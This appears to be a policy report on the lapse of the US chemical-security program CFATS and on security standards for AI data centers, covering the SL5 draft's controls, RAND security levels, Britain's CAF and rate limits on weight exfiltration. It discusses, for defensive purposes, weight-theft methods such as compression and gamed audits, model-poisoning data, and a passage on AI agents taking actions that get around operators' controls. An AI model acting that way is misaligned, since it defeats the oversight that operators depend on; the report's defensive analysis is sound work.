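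CISA and the companies and trade groups that GAO interviewed agreed that the worst loss was the check of employees and visitors against the government's terrorist watch list. CISA introduced the check in December 2015 for the riskiest facilities and extended it to the others in 2019. Facilities could send names to CISA or rely on certain other federal checks and credentials. When the program ended, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people.

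DHS says these checks identified 13 people on the list, or about one in every 38,000 people checked. The government spent about $500,000 a year on the checks for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. Whether this was good value depends partly on what those 13 people would have done, which nobody knows. Being on the list does not prove that someone was involved in a plot, though the checks may have discouraged others from applying.

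Companies can't run these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA find a way to offer the checks on a voluntary basis and ask Congress for the authority if necessary. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, and asked GAO to treat the recommendation as already carried out.

The remaining program is ChemLock, a voluntary one that CISA started as a pilot in 2021 and expanded after the lapse. It offers free security assessments, exercises, training and advice to any facility with dangerous chemicals. For a while, the program kept some of the inspectors' expertise available. But CISA's staff for chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency dropped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments.

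The lapse did not directly cause that fall. CISA still had 96 percent of its authorized chemical staff 14 months after losing its authority, and the cuts came with the government-wide reductions of 2025. A legally required program might have been harder to cut, but that is a guess. The cuts do show that the quality of a voluntary program depends on its staff. One company told GAO that its former CISA contact had brought together police, firefighters, social services and a railroad after an illegal campfire spread to the company's perimeter fence. The company said it would not have known whom to call without that contact.

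Companies also said they used to discuss their weaknesses candidly with CISA staff without fear of punishment. This candor was an advantage of almost never punishing anyone. It may also have depended on the program being mandatory, since the inspections brought the two sides together. The Congressional Research Service points to offshore oil and gas, where regulated firms take part in more voluntary security work than firms in some less regulated parts of the industry. That is only one comparison, and offshore firms may cooperate more for other reasons.

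By June 2026 CISA had not assessed how the lapse affected security. Its officials and the companies they dealt with believed that the risk had risen, which is some evidence, but both had reasons to want the program back. CISA could have used the lapse to answer some of the questions that the program never did, by asking a sample of facilities for permission to return and counting how many of the alarms and guards in its July 2023 records had disappeared. GAO could not use the old inspection data because CISA no longer kept them in a way that ensured their quality. CISA last completed an assessment of risks to the whole chemical sector in 2015. It drafted a new one in February 2025, then put it on hold during a White House policy review.

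Congress had still not restored the program three years later. A companion bill in the Senate had not advanced by September 2023, and in August 2026 DHS told GAO that it still had no authority to impose requirements on these facilities.

### The expiry date was a separate problem

Very little of this has to do with performance standards. Paul objected to federal spending, compliance costs and overlap between agencies, and he could have raised the same objections to a rule requiring an identical fence at every plant. The flexible design seems to have helped win support from the companies and perhaps the 409 votes in the House, but it could not help under a procedure that let one senator block the bill. The achievements of a prescriptive program, such as fences built, would have been easier to count, but it would still have been hard to show that they reduced the risk.

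A 2015 law that protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks has also been difficult to renew, though it contains no security standards. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October that Paul would not accept a long-term renewal unless it included a provision on speech. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a stopgap had extended the protections until December 11, while banks, utilities and other industries wanted them extended through 2035.

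In 2023 the expiry date discouraged lawmakers from examining whether the program worked, although such dates are usually defended as a way to make them do so. By Payne's account, the House committee rejected improvements to avoid complicating the renewal in the Senate, and the Senate committee had held no hearing by the day before the deadline. The date also gave each senator something to bargain with. It made planning harder for companies, which had to decide whether to buy equipment to comply with a rule that might not exist in two years. DHS officials had asked for a longer authorization in 2014 for much the same reason.

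Paul was still right that somebody should examine a program like this one from time to time. Congress could set a date for an independent evaluation and leave the duties in force until it votes to end them. A useless program might then continue for years because nobody gets around to repealing it, but for a program meant to prevent rare disasters, that seems less dangerous than letting a useful one lapse.

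### What can outlast the regulator

Some of the work CFATS required could continue without DHS, and some stopped the day the law lapsed. Accounts from the Congressional Research Service and GAO suggest the following division.

| Duty under CFATS | What it depends on | After the lapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Fences, locks and barriers** | Occasional upkeep | The owner can leave them in place |
| **Guards and alarm monitoring** | Wages every month | The owner can stop paying |
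| **Credit and similar background checks** | Commercial records | The owner can continue them |
| **Watch-list checks** | A government database | Ended |
| **Reporting chemicals and incidents** | A legal duty and an agency to receive the reports | The duty ended |
| **Following the approved plan** | Inspectors and penalties | Voluntary |

Equipment the owner has already paid for is likely to stay in place longest. But a camera is of little use if nobody watches the screen, so a site could keep all its hardware and still lose much of its security.

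Even if every owner kept every security measure in place, the program's coverage would shrink because new plants open and old ones change their chemicals. DHS was still finding new high-risk facilities about ten years after the program began, and nobody has that job now. A 1986 law still requires companies to report many hazardous chemicals to local emergency planners, but its purpose is to help firefighters rather than prevent theft. GAO estimated in 2018 that about 32 percent of high-risk facilities had at least one chemical that those reports might not cover.

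The type of rule affects how easily someone else can take over the checking. If a rule names a particular fence or lock, insurers, customers or state inspectors can use the same list to check sites. A performance standard with a number and a published test would be almost as easy to hand over. CFATS set loosely worded outcomes, and a plan was good enough because DHS officials had judged that its measures worked together. An outsider could not easily take over that judgment.

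This suggests that some of an AI data center's protections should not depend on an agency's yearly budget. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the building would keep working if the regulator disappeared, at least until the operator removed it. A customer could write the limit into its contract and pay an independent tester to check it. But a contract can't replace a government's knowledge of which foreign spies are interested in the site, or its checks of staff against secret records. Both require an agency with lasting authority, and an operator that relies on them needs a plan in case they stop.

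## Fixed security measures written for AI data centers

The draft SL5 standard for AI data centers contains many requirements that an outsider could check without judging a site's whole security plan. It takes most of its wording from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of controls, and fills in some of the blanks that NIST left to each organization.

### One control before and after an overlay

The catalog sorts controls into families, each with a two-letter code. Control PE-3(8) belongs to the family for physical and environmental protection, and the number in parentheses marks it as an enhancement of a more basic control. NIST's text is one sentence:

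> Employ access control vestibules at [Assignment: organization-defined locations].

The words in brackets are a parameter, a blank that the operator fills in. If an operator writes "the main lobby," it only has to build one vestibule there, and an auditor who finds it will record the site as compliant, even if the loading dock has an ordinary door.

An overlay can fill the blank for everyone who adopts it. With the value that Thiergart and colleagues chose for SL5, the control becomes:

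> Employ access control vestibules at all Red Zone entry and exit points.

A Red Zone is the physically hardened area that must contain every system with network access to protected information. Under the overlay's added guidance, each vestibule needs interlocking doors, at least two proofs of identity, and sensors that detect a second person following the first. A loading dock that opens into the Red Zone now needs a vestibule too, though the operator can avoid this by drawing the boundary to exclude the dock.

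An overlay saves work for organizations that already follow SP 800-53, because they only have to read the differences. NIST has written one for high-performance computing systems, the scientific supercomputers that AI data centers resemble, and Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on it. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) covers a project to write overlays for AI systems in general. The Foundation for American Innovation wants drafters to extend that work to the buildings and networks that support those systems.

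### The 43 controls in the SL5 draft

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. It has 43 controls in 10 families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **System and communications protection** | 11 | Put two encryptors on each link between sites |
| **Supply chain risk management** | 9 | Inspect critical hardware before first use |
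| **System and services acquisition** | 5 | Write chip security features into purchase contracts |
| **System and information integrity** | 5 | Let accelerators run only signed code |
| **Access control** | 4 | Hold all outside data in a staging area until it passes screening |
| **Physical and environmental protection** | 3 | Build vestibules |
| **Personnel security** | 3 | Screen staff again at fixed intervals |
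| **Configuration management** | 1 | Run only approved software near the weights |
| **Identification and authentication** | 1 | Make accelerators prove their identity before they exchange data |
| **Program management** | 1 | Run a program against insider threats |

The controls vary a lot in detail. Ten of the supply chain and acquisition controls mostly require the operator to apply an existing NIST guide, SP 800-161. A site that met all 43 controls would still be far from SL5, because the drafters plan to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information.

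Some of the companies that would have to comply helped write the draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers from AI labs, data center operators and chip providers among the participants, and the draft's acknowledgments include senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their involvement should keep the requirements feasible. It could also make the drafters reluctant to include measures that the labs dislike, though the draft doesn't seem lenient, since it includes airtight network isolation and windowless rooms.

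### Rules borrowed from classified rooms

The SL5 draft's requirements for the building rely on Intelligence Community Directive 705 and its accompanying standards, the US government's rules for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that also muffles sound. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them, and every pipe or cable that passes through the wall must leave the barrier intact.

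Red Zones also need protection against eavesdropping on the faint radio signals that all electronics give off. Racks that process the most sensitive models must have their own shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, or an equivalent. The drafters list as an open question whether a weaker specification would be enough.

The borrowed alarm response times are an awkward fit for AI data centers. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if secret material is left out, and within 15 if staff lock it in approved containers before leaving. Staff cannot lock a running server rack in such a container, so an AI data center would presumably need the 5-minute response.

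The SL5 draft limits how long guards may take to respond, but it sets no minimum time for which the walls and doors must delay an intruder. If intruders need four minutes after the alarm to remove a storage server and leave, guards who arrive in four and a half minutes meet the requirement but are too late to stop the theft.

The biggest change from the government's rules is who approves the room. In the SL5 version, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does it, and a private clearance replaces the government's. The drafters ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. A security officer whose employer has a billion dollars of accelerators waiting to be installed will be under pressure to approve the room, and an exact rule about walls doesn't help much if nobody independent inspects them.

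### Which values the draft fixes

Of the 43 controls, 36 contain at least one blank or choice. Thiergart and colleagues enter a value in 19 of these and leave the operator to decide the other 17, although their guidance sometimes narrows the options.

| Subject | Fixed by the draft | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Vestibules** | All entries to and exits from the Red Zone | Where the Red Zone begins |
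| **Links between sites** | Two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, validated to Level 3 of the federal standard for encryption hardware | Which products to buy |
| **Staff screening** | Repeat every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 for the most sensitive | When a change of role or a warning sign falls under the rule |
| **Two-person approval** | A specially cleared custodian takes part in any operation on the weights that needs two people | Which commands need two people |
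| **Approved software** | Only tested and signed code near the weights | How often to review the list |
| **Tamper protection** | Covers every place on the accelerator where confidential data is unencrypted | The mechanisms |
| **Screening of outside data** | Nothing enters until it passes | How suspicious something must be to fail |

The encryptor rule is highly prescriptive, and its reasoning is sound. If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one product, and the flaws are independent, the chance of getting through two products is 0.25 percent. But the draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers. Two manufacturers might buy the same encryption chip, and a flaw in that chip would raise the chance back to 5 percent even though the site still complied with the rule.

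The values are most exact for doors, walls and encryptors, with which governments have decades of experience, and least exact for problems specific to AI. For example, operators must screen all incoming data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model, but an auditor can confirm only that a site has a detector, not that it works. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so they also require operators to invest in research.

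Something similar happens with signed code. A signature proves that somebody approved a program, but an attacker who controls the host computer might run several approved programs in an unplanned order and leak data that none of them would leak alone. The drafters therefore add a performance standard to the list of measures, requiring the operator to ensure that approved work can't be exploited this way, and they suggest two possible methods. The limit on how fast data can leave the weight enclaves also combines the two approaches, since the mechanism is fixed but each operator works out the number.

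The required insider-threat program is a management duty. The label "prescriptive" fits the SL5 draft's requirements for the building and its equipment, but it fits the software requirements much less well.

### What the general checklists miss

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the way AI training sites work. The standards included SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common basis for audits of service companies. It found that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, and that many of their controls still apply. But their drafters did not have AI training in mind. Its analysis covers sites with a single owner and a single user. Guo and Tomlinson also considered shared sites and found many of the same gaps.

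**Traffic between accelerators.** Ordinary network security focuses on data entering and leaving the building, but in a training site far more data moves between the machines inside. If 20,000 accelerators each send 400 gigabits a second, they send 8,000 terabits a second in total, and inspecting all of it would take 8,000 firewalls that can each handle a terabit a second. These networks also let one machine read and write another's memory directly, so the data may bypass security software on the receiving machine.

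An auditor can mark a "network monitoring" requirement as met because the site has a good firewall at its outer edge. But an intruder already inside could copy model weights from a closely guarded server to a poorly guarded one without crossing that firewall.

**Management controllers**, the small processors that let administrators restart and update servers remotely, are a second way into every machine. Guo and Tomlinson cite known weaknesses that leak passwords, give attackers full remote access or let them move from the controller to the server. At a site that rents out whole servers, a malicious customer could plant code in a server's firmware that remains there for the next customer, and a check of the operating system would not detect it. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as the site's most sensitive network, because a break-in there can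 spread across the whole cluster.

Keeping many checkpoints, with some stored in other places, follows standard backup advice and protects a training run against faults, but every extra checkpoint gives a thief another copy to target. An attacker could also alter a checkpoint and wait for a fault to make the operator restart training from it. The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards don't cover these risks well enough, and it recommends strict access controls and integrity checks wherever checkpoints are stored.

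**Monitoring at very high speed.** In the example above, recording one-thousandth of the internal traffic would produce about 86,000 terabytes a day. The recording system must also avoid slowing the training. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits rely on snapshots, while models, data and access rights at these sites change continually. They recommend automatic logs at every point where someone handles the data.

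At shared sites, a customer may also be able to read data the previous customer left in an accelerator's memory if the operator doesn't clear that memory between jobs. A rule that only requires wiping disks would not prevent this.

Both analyses compare the assumptions behind existing standards with the design of AI data centers. This is a good way to find missing controls, but it can't show how often attackers exploit those gaps or which one an operator should close first.

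The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson is also groundwork for a standard rather than one a site could comply with. It advises that the gateway for model requests "should be rigorously monitored", but that advice doesn't specify what a builder should install or what an inspector should measure. The draft was open for comment until September 25, 2026.

### RAND's SL3 standard and the CAISI framework

Two other efforts were presented at the July workshop, according to the agenda from NIST (2026). Jair Aguirre presented the "RAND SL3 Standard", and Bennett Tomlinson presented an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" from CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agenda gives no details of either, and neither RAND nor CAISI seems to have released a text by early December.

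An SL3 standard, meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, would be more modest than the SL5 draft. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog essay, estimates that the leading AI companies are already at roughly SL3. In 2025, Thiergart guessed a little lower. If the essay is right, an SL3 standard would mostly write down what the leaders already do, but it would still be useful because it would make other companies catch up. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts in computer and hardware security, likewise recommends developing a standard in phases, starting with a baseline of current best practice.

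No talk on the agenda was about a standard for SL4, the level meant to protect against ordinary operations by leading state hackers. These operations are common enough that many valuable sites may need SL4 first. An SL5 site would also meet SL4, but it would cost much more.

The SL5 Task Force was also adapting the building rules it had borrowed. Luis Cosio, a task force member, presented "AI705," an overlay on the directive for classified rooms.

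In October, NIST's center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The practices address incidents in which an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that get around the operator's controls. They range from preparing technical controls to notifying the government, and include strengthening containment before restarting the agent.

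This partly fills a gap in the SL5 draft, which defers measures specific to AI models that act against their operators. But the agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and they tied the practices to NIST's existing cybersecurity guides instead of writing a fixed specification for a building.

### Why buyers and builders want exact measures

The SL5 draft requires accelerators that prevent the host computer from reading their memory, even if an attacker has taken over the host. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the host's main processor for this protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. The manufacturer has to include the required feature before it finishes the chip's design, so an operator that wants better chips in 2028 needs to ask for them years earlier. The request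 also has to be precise enough for an engineer, because a chip manufacturer can't fill an order for "protection from foreign spies."

An architect can add shielding and vestibules to a data center's drawings at modest cost. Adding them after construction may mean shutting down the data hall and moving the racks out, which an operator will put off. This is probably the strongest argument for fixed measures, because outcomes measured after the data center opens come too late to shape the building's design.

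Exact measures are also quick to audit. To check the rules on vestibules and encryptors, an inspector can walk the boundary of the Red Zone with a floor plan, then read the encryptors' labels and validation certificates. That might take a day. Under CFATS, teams of specialists had to judge whether each site's measures worked together, and a backlog of plans grew for years.

Fixed measures are also easy to write into contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that federal purchasing rules have made SP 800-53 mandatory for contractors. The firm expects that NIST's AI data center work may become mandatory in the same way. A government agency renting computing power could then require the measures from companies that want its business, without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

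### Poor fits and empty compliance

Wiley Rein advises companies to ask NIST for more flexibility. The firm helps companies comment on NIST drafts, so its advice isn't neutral, but the SL5 draft is too inflexible in some places.

One measure allows only people with the highest clearance to enter a Red Zone without an escort and requires two authorized people to be there at all times. This would be an inconvenience in an office full of secret documents, but it is a bigger problem in a large AI data center, where equipment fails every day. If a site needs 20 repairs a day and each takes two cleared people an hour and a half, the repairs require 60 hours of work, or seven or eight full shifts, every day from people who are hard to recruit and slow to vet. An operator short of cleared staff might let broken machines pile up or start clearing people too easily.

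Another rule bans "collaborative computing devices" from Red Zones and gives cameras as an example. The drafters presumably meant webcams, but read literally, the rule could also ban the security cameras an operator might use to check that two people were present.

Incident procedures from ordinary computing can fit AI data centers just as badly. A company that finds a suspicious office laptop disconnects it, but disconnecting a suspicious server may stop an entire training run. If 100,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, every idle hour costs $200,000. The Foundation for American Innovation lists this lost computing time among the factors that complicate containment. A fixed rule to disconnect immediately would make every false alarm expensive, while a rule that left the decision to the operator might let a thief continue copying data.

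A site can also follow every rule and still be easy to steal from. Its two encryptors might share a chip, its detector might miss the malicious data, and its security officer might have approved a room with a gap above the ceiling tiles. An audit that checks only that each item is present will pass the first two and may miss the third. The measures still have value, but a completed checklist is weaker evidence of what an attacker could do than of what the operator bought.

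In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) make the more basic objection that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside." They propose a custom design with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site. This leaves an attacker less to exploit because most of what the controls would have guarded isn't there.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* develops a similar idea for sites that only run finished models. It recommends purpose-built equipment with as few features as possible, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND argues that operators could build such sites now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But it acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for many other uses. A company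 serving millions of customers over the internet could hardly run its main business from one, so it will probably have to keep adding controls to general-purpose machines.

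## Outcome standards for AI data centers and how to test them

A regulator could require a data center to prevent theft of the model without prescribing specific measures such as vestibules and encryptors. It would be hard to tell whether a site complies before a theft happens, because an inspector cannot directly measure whether the site would prevent one, as they can measure a factory's emissions.

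### Why a clean record proves little

Known thefts are too rare for a regulator to learn much from them. In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked.

A site may also fail to notice a theft. Suppose one site has a 10 percent chance each year of having its model weights stolen, another has a 1 percent chance, and each site notices three in ten thefts. The chance of five years without a known theft is about 86 percent at the first site (0.97^5) and about 99 percent at the second (0.997^5), so usually neither site will have a known theft on its record.

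Thieves can stay hidden for years if they use software flaws that nobody else has found. RAND cites a 2017 study in which outsiders found such flaws a median of five years after an exploit developer did. A site breached this way could pass several annual inspections before anyone else found the flaw.

Attackers also adapt to a site's defenses, unlike most hazards that regulators test for, such as car crashes. A thief who learns that a site monitors for large transfers will make small ones, so a good result last year is weaker evidence that the site will be secure next year.

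Counting security measures does not solve this problem. DHS gave points for fences and alarms, but GAO found that the points did not measure any reduction in vulnerability. A regulator that wants an outcome standard has to accept some other evidence in place of the outcome.

### Four substitutes for seeing the outcome

In a **reasoned written case**, the operator makes a security claim and gives evidence for it. For example, an operator might claim that no employee can copy the weights alone, because every copy needs two people's approval and the software refuses a command that only one has approved. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the reasoning. Unlike a checklist, this shows whether the measures work together, but the conclusion depends on the premises being true. If an administrator can switch the software off, the claim is false, and the reviewer may never find out unless someone mentions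 that administrators can do this.

Mathematical proof is the strictest kind of written case, and RAND recommends it for critical parts of its highly secure inference data centers. A proof removes doubt about the logic, but not about whether the factory built the chip as designed or whether the designers thought of everything an attacker might try.

**Independent attack exercises.** The operator or the regulator hires people to try to break in. Under RAND's levels, an accredited outside firm tests the system at SL2, and by SL4 the exercises include physical break-ins and both manual and automated attempts to extract the weights. A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed one shows only that these testers didn't find one within their budget and rules.

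The testers also become less like the real attackers as the level rises. A $500,000 exercise has 1/2,000 of the budget of RAND's top attacker class. Secret flaws cost $10,000 to $2.5 million each on the open market, and RAND warns that defending against an attacker who has 50 of them is very different from defending against one who has two. A regulator can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start, such as an employee's password or control of one server, and seeing how much further they get. This tests whether the site can survive the failure of its outer defenses, which its owner should expect if a major intelligence agency targets it.

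**Measured physical limits.** Some properties of a site hold no matter who attacks it, such as the SL5 draft's cap on data leaving the weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap so that it works even if nobody notices an attempted theft. RAND's inference design also uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. An engineer can measure such limits without simulating an attacker. But the measurement covers only the link tested, and a limit on outgoing data does not prevent sabotage.

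**Continuous technical evidence.** Machines can report on their own condition continuously. With the right features, an accelerator can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what it is and which code it is running. From SL3 upward, RAND also recommends that operators frequently compare the software that guards the weights with a protected master copy. Operators need to know about a mismatch whether it comes from a break-in or an honest mistake.

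This sort of evidence can catch a lapse that happens the day after an inspection, but it comes from the equipment under attack. Commercial accelerators generally aren't built to resist physical attacks, so a valid signature may prove little if somebody has tampered with the chip. The SL5 draft has operators test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to check among other things that the attestations are valid and that the chips reject unsigned code. These tests are sensible, but they can't detect later tampering.

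### Passing the test without the security

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that performance rules can work poorly, especially when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor the performance. Security at an AI data center is hard to define, measure and monitor.

A performance standard may fail even when measurement is good. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, briefly makes this argument using the case of Volkswagen, which evaded the US limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years. The company's diesel cars had software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. The cars kept passing even though the limit was numeric and the laboratory had good instruments.

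The operator of an AI data center could distort the results of an attack exercise without special software. If it knew the date, it could put its best people on the night shift, postpone risky maintenance and declare half the network out of bounds, perhaps without lying.

Coglianese calls a milder version "teaching to the test." The firm meets the letter of the standard in whatever way suits it best, which undermines the standard's purpose. If a regulator measures how quickly guards notice an intruder at the door, the operator will spend its money on securing the door rather than on other ways in.

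People game checklists too, and Coglianese concedes that these problems can arise with any type of rule. But cheating on a checklist is easier to spot. If an operator fills in the blank for vestibules with "the main lobby", anyone who walks around to the loading dock can see the ordinary door there, whereas an inspector sees only a pass when an operator games a performance test.

Coglianese thinks performance standards may make some of these problems more likely. That seems right for tests the operator can schedule and influence, but much less so for tests it can't anticipate. The regulator could choose the testers, the date and the part of the site, and sometimes send a second team a few weeks after the first, when the night shift has returned to its usual routine.

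### The British framework

Britain uses a standard under which experts judge whether an organization complies. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, publishes the *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* (CAF) for organizations that run essential services. NCSC leaves enforcement to each industry's regulators.

The CAF has four objectives: managing risk, protecting against attacks, detecting them and limiting the harm. NCSC divides these into 14 principles and then into 41 "contributing outcomes." An assessor judges whether the organization has achieved each outcome, and can rate some as "partially achieved."

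Each outcome comes with a table of indicators. An organization normally passes only if every statement in the "achieved" column is true, and it fails if any statement in the "not achieved" column is true. On risk management, for example, an organization fails if it does not base its risk assessments on a clearly defined threat, a requirement CFATS would have had trouble meeting. It also fails if it applies measures from a control catalog without considering how they contribute to the security of its own systems. An operator that worked through SP 800-53 line by line without considering this would therefore fail, however many controls it had installed.

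NCSC warns against using the tables as an inflexible checklist. An assessor can excuse a missing indicator if other measures meet the same objective, which gives organizations a limited equivalence route. Each regulator sets its own target, called a profile, by choosing which outcomes matter most and how fully organizations must achieve them. The regulator can base the profile on the strength of attack an organization should withstand, much as RAND bases its levels on classes of attacker.

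The British government uses the CAF to assess its own critical systems through a scheme called GovAssure. Staff assess their system and write a case for each outcome, and an independent reviewer can raise or lower the rating. UK Government's *GovAssure detailed contributing outcome summary guidance* allows up to 1,500 words per outcome. It covers 39 outcomes, two fewer than CAF 4.0, so a complete case could run to 58,500 words. The reviewer's report is additional, and the specimen in UK Government's *GovAssure format example Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), written for a fictional ministry, is 55 pages long.

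Much of the CAF concerns management. One of its 41 outcomes is that the board directs security, and the indicators include regular board discussions and an accountable board member. These probably help, but a company that has both can still be robbed. Like CFATS, the CAF is less of an outcome standard than its vocabulary suggests. Its tables do describe failure more concretely than the CFATS guidance, which used phrases like "very low" and "extremely low," so two assessors at least start from the same statements.

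The CAF is not yet mandatory for data centers. According to the UK Government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, British data centers had no minimum requirements for cybersecurity or resilience. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create duties for sites whose computing equipment is rated at 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the site only for its own needs. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce them. The bill was still in Parliament in late November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Lords would consider it again on December 7. The data center duties also need secondary legislation before they take effect.

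It isn't settled whether Ofcom will use the CAF. The trade publication Capacity reported that operators will have to align with it, but the policy paper mentions only a statutory code of practice. Capacity may well be right, since the UK Government's consultation *Large Load Controllers* proposes a CAF profile for another industry that the bill would add, companies that remotely control large electrical loads. Those companies would assess themselves yearly, and the energy regulator would inspect them. The consultation explains that the existing regulations don't prescribe specific measures and that NCSC developed the CAF to supply the detail.

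The bill could also make outcomes a little easier to observe, because data center operators would have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact as well as those that did. Near misses should be more common than thefts, so Ofcom would have more incidents to learn from, provided operators notice them.

### How long a stolen model takes to leave

For one kind of harm, the theft of weights over a network, a regulator could write a much more exact outcome rule. Suppose it requires that a stolen copy of the weights take at least 90 days to leave the site. The purpose is the same as at the chlorine plant, where the guards win if help arrives before the intruders finish. The calculation is simple:

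time to leave = size of the file ÷ outbound rate.

A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits. If the site can send out at most 1 megabit a second, the file takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to leave, and the site complies.

But a thief can compress the file before sending it. Fourfold compression, which companies already use to run models more cheaply, cuts the transfer time to about 23 days. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief could shrink a small model 16-fold with little loss of ability, and that compression on that scale could cut a theft from months to days.

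The table adds an invented 5 percent chance each day that the operator notices the theft, independent of the day before.

| Size sent | Time at 1 megabit a second | Chance that the thief finishes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| **1 terabyte** (no compression) | 93 days | 1% |
| **250 gigabytes** (fourfold) | 23 days | 31% |
| **62.5 gigabytes** (16-fold) | 6 days | 74% |

The building, the cable and the limit are the same in all three rows. If the regulator had instead fixed the limit at 1 megabit a second, the site would comply in every row, even the one in which the thief usually succeeds. Under the 90-day rule, the operator would have to reduce the limit to about 64 kilobits a second once 16-fold compression became realistic, without any amendment to the rule.

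RAND suggested a stricter limit for researchers who work directly with the weights, which would keep their total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte file, the limit would be 10 gigabytes a year, or about 2,500 bits a second, roughly 1/400 of the limit in the example. RAND also recommends assuming that the file's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size, which would cut the allowance to 1 gigabyte a year.

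RAND's example of individual quotas is far looser. In it, up to 50 accounts can each take out 1 gigabyte a month, for a total of 50 gigabytes. At that rate, they could remove a tenfold-compressed copy in two months. Individual quotas therefore also need a cap on the total.

### What a strict limit costs

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defense that hardly affects legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work. Both groups may be right, but about different sites. A campus that only trains models may have fairly little to send out. If a serving site sends customers 100 million answers a day, however, each 2,000 characters long, it sends out 200 gigabytes of text a day. Under a limit high enough for that traffic, a thief could send out the whole one-terabyte file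 in five days, or a copy compressed 16-fold in about seven and a half hours.

Compression can also help the defender. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the text, reducing it to about 3 percent of its original size (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). The serving site could then operate while sending out only 6 gigabytes a day. At that rate, an attacker would need 167 days to send out the full file, or about 10 days for the copy compressed 16-fold. Customers would get shorter answers and would need a smaller model to decompress them.

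Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the site. Depending on the benchmark, the small model then solved between 7 and 72 percent of the problems that it had failed but a stronger model had solved. But on most of the benchmarks it did nearly as well when it answered the questions itself, so the ten bits account for only part of the improvement, and the method is still far from replacing a normal answer.

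Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. If they aren't, the operator needs other controls. RAND similarly warns that such limits may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous.

A limit can also be so strict that people work around it. The Regulatory Review describes how US regulators once required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so they left the caps off. Similarly, a researcher who has to wait a week for results to leave the enclave will be tempted to carry them out on a drive.

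### What the regulator would have to check

A regulator relying on the 90-day rule would need to know the size of the smallest useful copy. The operator has a reason to assume a large one, because a larger file justifies a faster connection. Chemical facilities that calculated their own distances of concern often got them wrong, even with a government tool. It would be safer for the operator to report the uncompressed size of the weights and for the regulator to publish the compression ratio that everyone must use. The regulator would also have to decide whether part of a model counts as a useful copy. RAND notes that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities in some designs, and a quarter of a copy compressed 16-fold could be transferred out in about a day and a half.

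The rule is about data leaving the site, so the regulator has to count every way out. Two links limited to 1 megabit a second each can carry the data out in half the time one would take. The management network and the backup system may have their own links. Data can also leave on drives, which the SL5 draft allows for large transfers if the operator encrypts and guards them. Somebody can carry a terabyte through a door in a few seconds, so meeting the 90-day requirement depends as much on the guards' search at the exit as on the network hardware.

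The limit itself is easy to test. An inspector can send out a gigabyte of random data, which doesn't compress, and time the transfer. At 1 megabit a second, it should take about two hours and 13 minutes. If the data arrives much sooner, the limit isn't working. The inspector should also find out who can change the setting, and repeat the test after maintenance. The SL5 draft requires tests of whether data can get out, but it lets the operator decide how often to run them. A regulator would want to set that frequency itself.

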